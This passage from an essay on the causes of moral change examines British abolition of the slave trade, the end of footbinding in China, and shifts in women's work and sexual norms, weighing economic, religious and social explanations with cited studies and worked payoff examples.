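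The British West Indies declined after Britain banned the slave trade. Deaths outnumbered births among the enslaved, and planters could no longer buy replacements from Africa. Between 1807 and 1834, the slave population fell by about 11% in Jamaica and 25% in the newer sugar colonies. Over the first thirty-five years of the ban, British West Indian sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in the competing slave economies more than tripled.

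Record output does not quite refute Williams, because he said that the islands grew too much sugar, and a glut can combine high output with low profits. Ryden, in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, defends this part of the argument and finds that overproduction had put the planters in real trouble shortly before 1807. It is still hard to show that the glut motivated Parliament. Established planters stood to gain if abolition stopped others from opening up new land, yet their lobby opposed it.

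David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, reviewed the dispute in the New York Review of Books in 1988 and thought that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis. But he noted that neither Drescher nor his supporters had explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were declining. Davis suggested that these people may have been thinking of older colonies such as Barbados. Politicians act on what they believe, so even a mistaken belief in decline could have made abolition easier to vote for.

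Williams's first claim has gained more support recently. Heblich, Redding and Voth (2022), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, used compensation records from the 1830s to find out where slaveholders lived and how much they owned. Because rich districts might attract both slaveholders and factories, the economists used chance differences in slave wealth caused by the weather, which affected how many captives died on the Atlantic crossing and therefore how much investors made. Places with more slave wealth for this reason had fewer farm workers, more cotton mills and more valuable property. They estimate that slavery raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of growth. They were still revising the paper for the *Review of Economic Studies* in mid-2026. VoxEU notes that other economic historians have long disagreed, holding that slave-trade profits were no higher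 than those of other businesses and were small compared with the whole economy.

If Heblich and his colleagues are right, their finding supports the material explanation of abolition less than Williams would have hoped. It helps explain how Britain became industrial, but not why an industrial country would give up a source of wealth. It does undermine the comforting view that industry was a clean alternative to slavery, since some mills owed their existence to slave wealth.

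### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimated what the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain between 1808 and 1867. They counted eight kinds of loss and expressed each as an average annual share of national income.

| Loss | Percentage of national income |
|---|---|
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
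| The slave trade itself, with supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The entries add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have included those exports in the slave-trade entry.

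The method is a bigger source of uncertainty. Only 0.14 percentage points of the 1.8% total is money the government spent. Most of the rest is business that Britons would have done if they had kept trading and importing slaves, which nobody can observe. Lost business also overstates lost income, because ships, sailors and capital can usually move from one trade to another. The true cost may therefore have been well under 1.8%. Even half that figure would far exceed the cost of most later efforts to help foreigners. Rich countries' aid without commercial conditions, for example, averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mainly of disease.

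The most visible expense was the £20 million paid to slave owners as compensation. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt, this was between 5 and 6% of a year's national product, and people at the time expected to pay it off with a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years. Most abolitionist leaders objected that slave owners deserved no payment because nobody could rightfully own a person. Though Parliament's upper-class members agreed that slavery should end, they did not accept that slaves had never been property, and they paid because they feared setting a precedent against private property.

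Many supporters knew abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade, though they said they expected to sell less to Africa without it. Later, a tariff that favoured sugar from Britain's own colonies over slave-grown foreign sugar cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, in total nearly three times the compensation. But in 1846 Parliament equalised the duties. Cheap sugar came in from Cuba and Brazil, where planters bought more slaves to grow it.

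The navy kept up its patrols all the same. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to withdraw the patrols. The study found that members voted to keep them mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. A member might also have voted on principle because his constituents insisted on it.

### Why then?

In Kaufmann and Pape's own explanation, concern for Africans as such played little part. Dissenters believed that God punished nations as well as individuals. The loss of the American colonies in 1783 looked like the start of that punishment, and in 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen was still explaining Britain's wars as God's judgment for what it did in Africa and the West Indies. Slavery was also connected to the Dissenters' enemies at home. The Church of England, which made them pay tithes and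 marry in its chapels, owned two slave plantations on Barbados, and colonial planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries.

The Dissenters argued that slavery was wrong, but many of them risked so much to stop it because they feared God would punish them and their country. This complicates the idea that moral argument ended slavery. Their fear still depended on the moral judgment, since they would hardly have expected God to punish a nation for something innocent.

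Committed abolitionists never came near a majority. In the years before 1807, Wilberforce could count on about thirty members of the Commons. But the cause was popular, and it threatened the ruling class less than the alternatives did. Tories could end the slave trade without widening the vote at home, and doing so made them look responsive to the public. By 1833 abolitionists had more direct leverage over politicians because they could offer or withhold votes. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class, and Dissenters became about 21% of the electorate. Between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats that year.

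In *Moral Capital*, Brown argues that the American Revolution was central to the rise of British antislavery. After Britons and colonists had blamed each other for slavery during the quarrel, opposing it became a way to show virtue. The credit this earned could help with other goals, such as the Evangelicals' effort to make serious religion respectable. This account explains why an old opinion became a movement in the 1780s. It also makes the movement look dependent on chance, since antislavery might have remained only an opinion if the war had been different.

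Other historians looked for a subtler cause in capitalism than profit. Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that the market had changed how people thought about responsibility. In his view, people rarely feel guilty about distant suffering unless they have a familiar way to relieve it. Most of us could sell our belongings, fly abroad and save a starving stranger, but nobody calls us murderers for staying at home. Haskell said that trade taught people to keep long-term promises and to trace the remote consequences of their actions. Someone with those habits could see that a purchase helped sustain the slave trade. Fox's calculation about five pounds of sugar a week is a good example of this thinking, although people can also make such calculations for a cause they already support.

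Haskell was arguing against Davis, who had suggested in 1975 that antislavery helped to make wage labour acceptable. If oppression meant the lash and the chain, a cotton worker on low pay counted as free. Haskell thought this required too much self-deception from sincere people. Davis replied that it required none, because people can honestly hold a view that also suits their class. John Ashworth, another critic of Haskell, thought the market was too broad a cause, since slaveholders depended on it too, and pointed instead to the spread of wage labour. He argued that where people sold their work to strangers, family and conscience seemed the only checks on selfishness, and slavery broke up families and overrode the slave's conscience.

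Davis's 1988 review adds an economic argument from the historian David Eltis. In the early eighteenth century, British employers relied on low wages and harsh vagrancy laws to make people work. Later they discovered that people would work harder to buy goods such as sugar, and forced labour began to look backward as well as cruel. This account seems too closely tied to employers' interests to explain the petitions by itself, but it helps explain why so few employers opposed them.

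None of these three accounts easily explains the Dutch case. The Dutch had lived by trade and wages for as long as the British, yet they produced no mass movement against slavery and kept it in their colonies until 1863.

Enslaved people had resisted for as long as there had been plantations. In Saint-Domingue, the richest sugar colony in the world, the revolt of 1791 destroyed slavery and led to the independent state of Haiti in 1804. It showed the British that a slave society could collapse, but it also frightened conservatives, who linked abolition with revolution. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 more clearly helped the abolitionist cause, because planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches just before an election in which newly enfranchised Methodists and Baptists could vote. Williams himself ended his book with slave unrest and thought that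 by 1833 the choice was between emancipation from above and from below.

Revolt alone cannot explain the timing of abolition, because earlier revolts in Jamaica had led to reprisals and no reform. By 1831, Britain had a movement ready to use the news of a revolt. This fits the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that social movements bring about much of moral change.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

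In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition as his main example of a contingent change in values. He calls a change contingent if it would not otherwise have happened, or not for a long time. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that his conclusion relies heavily on Brown's research. MacAskill is sometimes cautious about the claim, as in remarks quoted in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, where he calls abolition "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

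His argument rests on the rarity of such movements. Many civilisations kept slaves, and some people in them had doubts about it. But according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Brown, no lasting and successful campaign appeared before the British one. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent campaigns, so that if one failed, another could succeed.

This is weaker than it sounds, because Britain was also the first nation to industrialize. Someone who thinks that industry ends slavery would expect the first successful campaign to be in Britain, and no earlier than the eighteenth century. Once Britain had begun pressing other governments to follow, nobody could find out what they would have done on their own.

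MacAskill also sets aside resistance by the enslaved because he thinks it needs no special explanation. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* reproduces the passage, in which he quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious". But resistance could have decided the outcome even if its causes are easy to explain. If slaves were always going to revolt, and revolts were going to make slavery steadily more expensive to defend, abolition was less contingent than MacAskill suggests.

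The argument that industry would have ended slavery anyway begins with the advantages of wage labour. Employers can hire and dismiss wage workers as trade changes, and workers with wages buy what factories make. Free workers also have reasons to oppose slavery. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the American North, where many white farmers feared that rich slave owners would buy up the best land. Morris, too, treats slavery as a feature of farming societies. A reply to the essay proposes a compromise close to the affordability model.

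Nineteenth-century evidence gives little support to the argument that industrialisation undermined slavery. Eltis found that slavery became more valuable as industry grew, because of demand from factory towns for cotton, sugar and coffee. Slaves worked in technically advanced Cuban sugar mills. Slave prices kept rising, and slavery flourished in Cuba, Brazil and the American South until governments acted against it after 1860. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labour on a huge scale in industrial economies. Industry might still have undermined slavery eventually, but these cases give no indication of when.

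Estimates of how much Britain's own pressure reduced the slave trade measure different things. Eltis estimated that without it, slavers would have shipped about 290,000 more Africans across the Atlantic, in addition to the roughly 2.25 million who arrived between 1811 and 1860, which makes the reduction about a ninth. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the trade, but their figure reflects how it finally stopped, chiefly through coercion of Brazil in 1850 and of Cuba later. For decades the patrols reduced the trade only modestly, and it collapsed when the buyers' governments gave in.

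### The five tests

The order of events counts against the mirror model. Opinion had turned against the slave trade by the 1780s, but the West Indian share of British trade was still rising twenty years later. Slower changes, such as the growth of towns, literacy and wage labour, did come before the campaign, which is consistent with both the affordability model and Davis's account of free labour.

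Countries with similar economies also developed different values. The Dutch had no mass movement against slavery. France freed its slaves during the Revolution, restored slavery in 1802 and abolished it again only in 1848. Denmark decided in 1792, before Britain, to end its slave trade. But the trade mattered little to the Danish economy, and Danish officials expected Britain and France to abolish theirs and then pressure smaller countries to do the same. These contrasts support explanations based on religion, politics and argument over economic ones, though no other country was as industrial as Britain.

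Wilberforce's side put much the same case to Parliament from 1791 to 1805 and lost, then won in 1807, which makes the run of bills almost an experiment. By 1807, the navy had destroyed the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar, Napoleon had restored slavery and so made abolition patriotic, and Pitt's death had brought in a government willing to sponsor the bill. The arguments alone were plainly not enough. They had failed partly for lack of security, as the affordability model would predict, and partly for lack of allies in office, a factor that has little place in any of the four models.

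The reformers accepted an economic loss, which is the best evidence against simple self-interest as an explanation. But the loss was bearable, since West Indian sugar came to about 4% of national income in 1805–06, and Britain grew richer while its sugar colonies declined. A poorer country might have heard the same moral arguments and kept slavery. This supports the affordability explanation and is hard to reconcile with the selection model, under which rivals that kept slavery should have gained enough to make Britain regret giving it up.

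It is harder to say whether opposition to slavery could outlast the material conditions that supported it, because no industrial society has yet gone back to farming with muscle power. The closest test came after 1838, when freed workers refused plantation discipline and free-grown sugar cost more than slave-grown sugar. Britain did not restore slavery, but it shipped hundreds of thousands of indentured labourers from India to Trinidad and Guiana under contracts that bound them to the estates. The belief that nobody may own another person survived the loss of profits, but the planters found a form of bound labour that most of the British public accepted.

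## The end of footbinding in China

Mothers in much of China bound their daughters' feet for centuries, then stopped in the first half of the twentieth century. According to Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), a mother began when her daughter was about six to eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. The aim was a bowed, pointed foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful. Some girls developed gangrene, and Mackie cites an estimate that perhaps one in ten died. A milder form folded the toes under without breaking the arch, and women could undo it later.

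Nobody counted bound feet across the whole empire. Mackie reports an estimate that 50 to 80% of women had bound feet in 1835, depending on the place, with exceptions mainly among the poorest families, who needed women to work in the fields or workshops. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates estimate that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century. They call this conservative, but they assume that half of Han Chinese women lived where people practised binding.

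The best-known figures on how fast footbinding ended come from the sociologist Sidney Gamble, who studied Ting Hsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing. In Mackie's summary, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These are years of birth. Big Think's *How to Change Society* quotes Appiah as saying that 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and no woman born after 1919 did. Parents made the decision some years after a girl's birth, so the change happened roughly between the late 1890s and the mid-1920s. The zero is slightly less certain than the other figures, because EncycloSearch, an online encyclopedia, dates the survey to 1929, when the youngest girls had not yet reached the usual age for binding. Even so, footbinding went from nearly universal among Ting Hsien's grandmothers to rare among its small girls.

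People had objected to binding long before this. The Manchu emperors tried to abolish it in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century. According to Mackie, none of these efforts had any apparent effect.

### Why no family could stop alone

Mackie explains this by treating footbinding as a self-enforcing convention, a practice each family keeps up because others do, and which no family gains by abandoning on its own. He thinks it began at court as a way for emperors to keep thousands of consorts faithful. Families who hoped to marry a daughter upwards copied it, then the families below copied them, until parents everywhere believed that a girl with natural feet would not find a decent husband. By then the original purpose no longer mattered. Driving on the left is also a self-enforcing convention. When a religious party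 in Pakistan told the pious to drive on the right, accidents forced it to withdraw the order within two weeks.

An example with invented payoffs shows how such a convention can last for centuries and then collapse. Suppose 101 families marry among themselves, and each has a son and a daughter. A family's payoff combines its daughter's health with her marriage prospects. If the family binds her feet, it gets 40 points, plus half a point for each other family that has given up binding, because small feet are more of a distinction when they are rare. If it leaves her feet alone, it gets 10 points, plus one point for each other family that has given up binding, because only their sons would marry her.

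| Other families that have given up binding | Payoff from binding | Payoff from natural feet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 55 | 40 |
| 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 90 | 110 |

When every family binds its daughters' feet, each has 40 points, and a family that stops alone falls to 10. If all the families stopped, each would have 110, but no family can bring that about by itself.

If 31 families stop together, each has 30 companions and gets 40 points, so they are no worse off than before, and every new recruit makes them better off. Once more than 60 families have stopped, natural feet are the better choice for everyone, and the rest will follow without a pledge. Until then, a family can gain by quietly breaking its promise. With 30 companions, it would get 55 points instead of 40. Mackie writes that the temptation to renege disappears at the first threshold (31 families here), but on his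 own diagram, as in this example, it lasts until the second (just over 60), so something else has to keep families to their word between the two.

A society that wanted to end binding therefore had to recruit families who married one another, since supporters living far apart were unlikely to do so. It had to commit the sons as well as the daughters, and make the promise public so that a family that broke it would lose face. Missionaries founded the first such society for their converts in 1874, borrowing the public pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women started a society for the non-Christian elite in 1895, and Chinese reformers set up their own in 1897, which eventually had 300,000 members. That was fewer than one in a thousand of the population, so the pledges can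 only have worked where members lived close together or where other people copied them.

Argument also matters in this account. Suppose campaigners persuade every family that binding is worse than they had thought, which takes 10 points off binding and adds 10 to natural feet. When everyone binds, binding now brings 30 points and stopping alone brings 20, so every family keeps binding even though it disapproves. But the second threshold has fallen from 60 families to 20, so the 31 who pledged are already past it and everyone else gains by joining them. If the campaign had shifted each payoff by more than 15 points, it would have ended binding without any pledges. Mackie accepts that this could happen but considers it optimistic.

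Mackie thinks female genital cutting in Africa is a convention that traps people in the same way. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60% of the women wanted the practice abolished, but 66% planned it for their own daughters. In a later essay, Mackie reports that by 1998 villagers in Senegal had come up with the pledge themselves, without knowing his theory, and that it had worked. This is good evidence that pledges can end a convention, though it cannot show that they ended footbinding in China.

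### A national disgrace

Mackie's theory explains how a pledge could work, but it explains less well why Chinese reformers took it up in the 1890s. Appiah attributes this to collective shame, which he thinks also gave momentum to the campaign against the slave trade. Jonathan Haidt's *Review of THE HONOR CODE* summarises Appiah's account of how this shame arose in China. Campaigners had argued without success that China needed strong mothers to bear strong children. Then, when China had just lost wars to Japan and the European powers, members of the elite discovered that foreigners were passing round photographs of Chinese women's feet.

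Kang Youwei, an official and reformer, persuaded the emperor to impose a short-lived ban on binding in 1898, arguing that the practice shamed China before the West and wasted women's labour. *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010) quotes Appiah saying that the campaign against footbinding succeeded partly because it created organisations with public pledges and did not rely on rhetoric. Appiah therefore doesn't claim that shame was enough, and his account fits well with Mackie's.

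Kang's reasons were mostly about China's strength and reputation. A father can be embarrassed because foreigners laugh at a custom without believing that he has wronged his daughter. The moral objection alone had failed for generations, though people who already accepted it may have helped the campaign. The account describes people who read newspapers and cared what foreigners thought, but most Chinese families at the time were farmers.

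### Girls' handwork

The anthropologists Bossen and Gates asked village women instead. One woman in Shaanxi said that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, telling her that no family would want her otherwise. Her mother made her walk home, then sat her down to spin. She spun thread for her own family and also spun other people's cotton for money or steamed bread.

Mothers said they bound their daughters' feet so the girls could marry, but Bossen and Gates think the girls' spinning mattered more. Village families depended on cloth and thread they could sell. A girl could start producing them at about seven, and binding kept her seated at an age when children don't like to sit still. When factories began to make cheap yarn and cloth, this work lost its value and mothers had less reason to bind their daughters' feet.

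Bossen and Gates interviewed 1,943 elderly women in villages across eight provinces for their book, according to a review by Lin Jiao of Beijing Foreign Studies University, and also drew on Gates's earlier survey of nearly 5,000 women in Sichuan. They found that girls who did handwork for income were significantly more likely to have bound feet than girls who did not, and that binding declined earlier where girls did no commercial handwork. Bossen told the Harvard Gazette (*Unraveling a brutal custom*, 2011) that in their Yunnan studies, the odds that a girl doing paid handwork would have bound feet were 4.5 to 1.

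The association between handwork and footbinding looks weaker with more controls. In *Economic Correlates of Footbinding*, Melissa Brown and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) used much of the same survey material, from twelve provinces, and controlled for county, year of birth, family wealth and education. Girls who did commercial handwork were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet outside Sichuan, but only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. The result outside Sichuan did not quite hold up when they resampled the data, and whether a girl's mother had bound feet was a better predictor. They also found that, overall, girls with bound feet spun no more cotton a day than other girls. If mothers bound their daughters' feet to make them spin more, it doesn't seem to have worked, although binding may have made girls start younger or sit for longer.

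Jiao finds Bossen and Gates's book convincing on why footbinding ended but less convincing on why mothers bound their daughters' feet. She points out that some girls were bound at four and others at fifteen, which does not match the age at which girls learned to spin. She also objects that Bossen and Gates never tested marriage as a rival explanation.

### Did bound feet bring better marriages?

In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), Melissa Brown and colleagues, including Bossen and Gates, used data on 7,314 rural women to test whether bound feet helped women marry into better-off families. They compared each woman's parents with her husband's family by whether they owned land, a house and a draft animal. About 31% of women married into a better-off family, 22% married into a poorer one, and the rest stayed at the same level. Bound feet made no significant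 difference to these outcomes, except in Sichuan, where women with bound feet married up more often. Girls did not need bound feet to find a husband either, since 99% of the women married, but only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had their feet bound.

This is a serious problem for the claim that binding was necessary for marriage, at least by then, but it is less of a problem for Mackie than it seems. Outside Sichuan, the study includes no women who married before 1925, and by that time people in the coastal cities had already given up binding. In the invented example, binding and natural feet have equal payoffs at the tipping point, so a researcher who arrived then would find no advantage in either. China also had 15 to 20% more marriageable men than women, so almost any woman could marry. Still, a theory that predicts a large penalty for natural feet should be supported by a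 measurement of that penalty from some time and place, and so far Mackie's evidence is mostly what parents believed.

Marriage may have mattered more while the custom was spreading. In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) find from archival data that better opportunities for men to rise in society encouraged binding, presumably because there was more to gain from a good match. They also find that a greater loss of women's labour discouraged it.

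### Why some villages stopped decades later

People in the coastal cities seem to have stopped binding girls' feet in the first two decades of the twentieth century. In all ten Sichuan counties in the 2012 study, at least 40% of girls born in 1920–24 still had their feet bound. At most of the northern sites, the share stayed above 65% for girls born as late as 1929, then dropped sharply for those born later. In Luliang, in Yunnan, the share was over 80% even for girls born in the early 1940s.

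The Nationalist ban of 1912 can't explain these regional gaps in when footbinding ended, since it applied to the whole country. Melissa Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that women who had heard of a ban as girls were just as likely to have had their feet bound as women who had not. This evidence is indirect, because their parents made the decision, but many women also said that their families unbound their feet to avoid a fine and bound them again afterwards. National shame doesn't explain the gaps either, because it would have had to reach Yunnan thirty years later than other places.

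Cheap yarn is a better explanation. It reached each district when a railway, a dredged river or a decent road did, and in some markets raw cotton came to cost more than the thread women spun from it. But officials, new fashions and city relatives travelled by the same routes, and Mackie would also expect binding to end first in the cities and then in places whose families married into city families. Even among girls in the same county, though, handwork is associated with binding. This favours the yarn explanation because there is no obvious reason why spinners' families should have been more cut off from new opinions than their neighbours.

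Both sides cite Ting Hsien. Mackie uses it to show how suddenly a convention can collapse, while Bossen and Gates reexamined the case and concluded that industry had ended footbinding there.

Cheap yarn and pledges could have worked together, each making the other less necessary. In the invented example, if yarn takes 20 points off the value of binding, a family still loses by stopping alone, but it now takes only 20 families stopping together for the rest to follow. If yarn takes off more than 30 points, every family stops without a pledge. The villages probably did not need organised pledges, since Gates's interviewees hardly ever recalled hearing any campaign against binding. The early converts pledged before mills had spread through the coastal cities, but they were few and had a church to hold them to their pledges. In those cities the campaign, the bans and the mills all arrived at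 about the same time, and no survey exists that could separate their effects. The campaign probably ended binding sooner there, perhaps by years, but it seems unlikely to have done so in Luliang.

In the countryside, opinion seems to have been the last thing to change. Some mothers kept telling their daughters to bind their feet after spinning no longer earned money, and many women who took off their bindings remembered their mothers warning them they would never marry.

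## Women's work, marriage and sexual norms

In 1900 only 6% of American women had had sex before marriage by age 19, according to *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014). By the early twenty-first century the figure was 75%. Between about 1850 and 2000, wives in most rich countries gained the vote, paid work outside the home and control of their own property. Technology is an obvious possible cause, as it was with footbinding, and economists have much better data for testing it here.

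### The plough

Morris traces farming societies' ideas about women to large families and heavy housework, but makes an exception for societies that farmed with hoes. The Danish economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1970 that the choice of tool made the difference. A woman can hoe with small children nearby and stop when one of them needs her. Ploughing takes a strong grip and bursts of strength to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it, and it is unsafe with a toddler nearby. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. So where people ploughed, men took over the fields and women worked at home. Boserup thought that people came to see this arrangement as natural and continued to see it that way after they stopped farming.

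Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested her idea on most of the world. They started from a database of 1,265 pre-industrial societies, about one in seven of which used the plough. Women in the plough societies did much less of the farm work relative to men, by almost a point on a five-point scale. They then matched these societies to the 7,612 languages spoken today and used a population map to estimate what share of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. They compared these shares with modern statistics and surveys, allowing for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies.

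The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people whose ancestors all used the plough and people whose ancestors never did.

| People compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Women in the labour force | 12.4 lower |
| Countries | Firms with a woman among the main owners | 15.2 lower |
| Countries | Women's share of seats in parliament | 4.8 lower |
| Districts in the same country | Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs | 10 higher |
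| Districts in the same country | Women in the labour force | 0.2 lower |
| Ethnic groups in the same district, eight countries | Women in the labour force | 4 lower |
| Daughters of immigrants, United States | Women in the labour force | 4 to 6 lower |
| Children of immigrants, Europe | Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs | 7 to 9 higher |

These differences are sizeable, but the plough accounts for only about 6% of the variation in women's employment between countries. The difference in employment also disappears when districts of the same country are compared. Alesina and colleagues suspect this is because the survey did not record ethnicity, so they had to guess people's ancestry from where they lived. Censuses that do record ethnicity show a gap in six of the eight countries they could study. The exceptions are Mongolia, where people lived mainly by herding, and the Philippines,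 where nobody has explained the result.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who already wanted women at home may have been more willing to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used an instrument, something that encouraged ploughing but should have had no other effect on gender roles. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing because farmers must prepare a lot of land in a short time, while sorghum and millet benefit much less. Soil and climate determine which of these crops will grow, regardless of farmers' views about women. This method raises the estimated effect on women's employment from 12.4 points to 21.6.

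The larger figure is doubtful. If the plough were the only link between crops and women's work, both groups of crops should lead to the same estimate, and a standard statistical test rejects this. Women's employment today is about 19 percentage points higher where ancestral land was suited to sorghum and millet, yet such land made hardly any difference to whether people adopted the plough, so something else about the land or its people must matter. Land suited to wheat, barley and rye raised plough use by 74 percentage points and lowered women's employment by 10.6. Dividing 10.6 by 0.74 gives a reduction of about 14 points, which is close to the simple comparison and probably a better guide than the larger figure. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) uses the study to illustrate what economists can still learn when their instruments fail a test of this kind. The estimates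 from the two crop groups do not conflict in this way for firm ownership or seats in parliament.

Later checks have mostly supported the original finding. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), in *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, repeated the analysis with machine learning and found an even larger effect on women's employment. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that the link holds for other measures of inequality and after adjusting for the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, suspect that many results linking the distant past to the present look far more certain than they are because the studies didn't adjust properly for this tendency. The plough finding could have the same problem, since nearly all Europeans ploughed and most people in sub-Saharan Africa did not,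 but Alesina and colleagues get similar results when they leave out either region.

### Values that outlasted the farm

The immigrant families in the table provide the best evidence on whether a value can survive without the conditions that produced it. Alesina and colleagues studied people who grew up in the United States or Europe with a parent from abroad. They live under the same laws as their neighbours and look for work in the same job markets, so any remaining difference between them probably comes from their upbringing. Economists often use this "epidemiological approach" to separate culture from other causes, as Gay notes in a paper for the Institute for Replication.

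The effect was stronger among married women in the United States, whose employment was 9 to 14 percentage points lower if their own parents came from plough countries. The husband's family seems to matter too. A wife was about 5 or 6 points less likely to work if his parents came from a plough country, although this comparison did not allow for where her own parents came from. Alesina and colleagues compared the table's figures for immigrants' children, married or not, with the differences between whole populations, and estimate that upbringing accounts for a third to a half of the plough's effect. Laws, markets and institutions presumably account for the rest.

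Emigrants are not typical of the people they leave behind, and they may settle among compatriots who keep up the old customs. The European result is also about half as large without controlling for the wealth of the parents' country. Even so, these findings are hard to reconcile with the mirror model, because nothing about the economy of modern Sweden or California rewards attitudes that came from plough farming.

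Argument does not seem to have preserved these attitudes either. Alesina and colleagues describe them as rules of thumb, which save people from working out what to do in each situation. A boy who learns that a wife belongs at home can pass this on to his son without hearing the reason for it. The rule can also last because a country that discourages women from working may come to specialise in heavy industry, which offers women few jobs. Part of the effect may also operate through religion, because controlling for it reduces the gap in employment from 12.4 points to 9.9.

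Some societies may hold on to old rules more tightly than others. Giuliano and Nunn proposed in 2021 that people care less about tradition if their ancestors lived in a changeable climate, where inherited rules were often wrong. *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication of their work, found major inconsistencies between what the original article described and what its code did. The link between climate and tradition was less clear after the replicators made the two consistent.

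Values that have lasted for centuries can still change quickly. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 who were in the labour force rose from 25% to 46%. Ancestral plough use cannot explain that rise, since Americans had the same ancestors throughout. It helps explain why some countries are behind others at any given date, but not why nearly all the rich ones moved in the same direction.

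### Appliances and the pill

Twentieth-century inventions are more likely explanations for the trend. In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu credited electrical appliances. They cite a test from the 1940s in which a farm wife took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment. In their model, each household decides whether to buy the machines and whether the wife should take a job. As the machines get cheaper, more households buy them and more wives take jobs. They estimate that the falling price of the machines accounts for more than half of the century's rise in married women's employment.

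The timing of the fall in housework fits poorly with the claim that household machines freed women to take jobs. Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of working age cut their housework by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, when most homes acquired the machines, and by another twelve between 1965 and 2005. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had already suggested that the early savings were small because families expected clean clothes more often once washing was easy. Some of the later fall may be a result of women's employment rather than a cause of it, because someone with a full-time job has less time for housework.

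American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, but in many states young unmarried women could not legally get it without their parents' consent until the late 1960s or early 1970s. States changed these rules at different times, often because they had lowered the age of majority for other reasons. In a 2002 study, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used these differences to compare college graduates who had access to the pill when young with others who did not. Those with access married later and were more likely to train for professions such as law and medicine.

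Goldin and Katz suggest that the pill made long professional training less risky for women, because a pregnancy was less likely to interrupt it. The pill also let couples postpone marriage without giving up sex. A woman who spent her twenties in medical school could therefore expect to find plenty of unmarried men when she finished, even if she never took the pill herself.

Caitlin Myers re-examined the state laws in 2017 and found that legal abortion, not the pill, had allowed large numbers of women to delay marriage and motherhood, though she thought the pill had probably helped to change sexual behaviour. If she is right, technology mattered less than Goldin and Katz thought, and the law mattered more. Legislators and judges had to decide to allow abortion, and people argued with them about it in openly moral terms.

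### How contraception could reduce shame

Goldin and Katz set out to explain what women did, while Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also try to explain what people thought was right. This makes the latter's model a more direct test of the material explanation.

In the model, a young woman weighs the pleasure of sex against the risk of having a child outside marriage. A child would lower her earnings and hurt her chances of marrying well, and she would feel ashamed. Her parents decide how much shame to teach her. They care how her life turns out, but they know she will make her own choice, and teaching her takes effort. She also feels less shame if more of her friends are having sex.

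A simplified example with invented numbers shows why better contraception could lead parents to stop instilling shame. Suppose sex is worth 50 points to a daughter, and having a child would mean a loss of 60 points later in life. Her parents care only about the later loss. If the risk of pregnancy is 70%, her expected loss is 42 points, so without shame she will go ahead. To stop her, her parents must instill about 12 points of shame that she would feel if she had a child, because 0.7 × (60 + 12) is just over 50. If each point of shame takes them half a point of effort, they use 6 points of effort to prevent an expected loss of 42.

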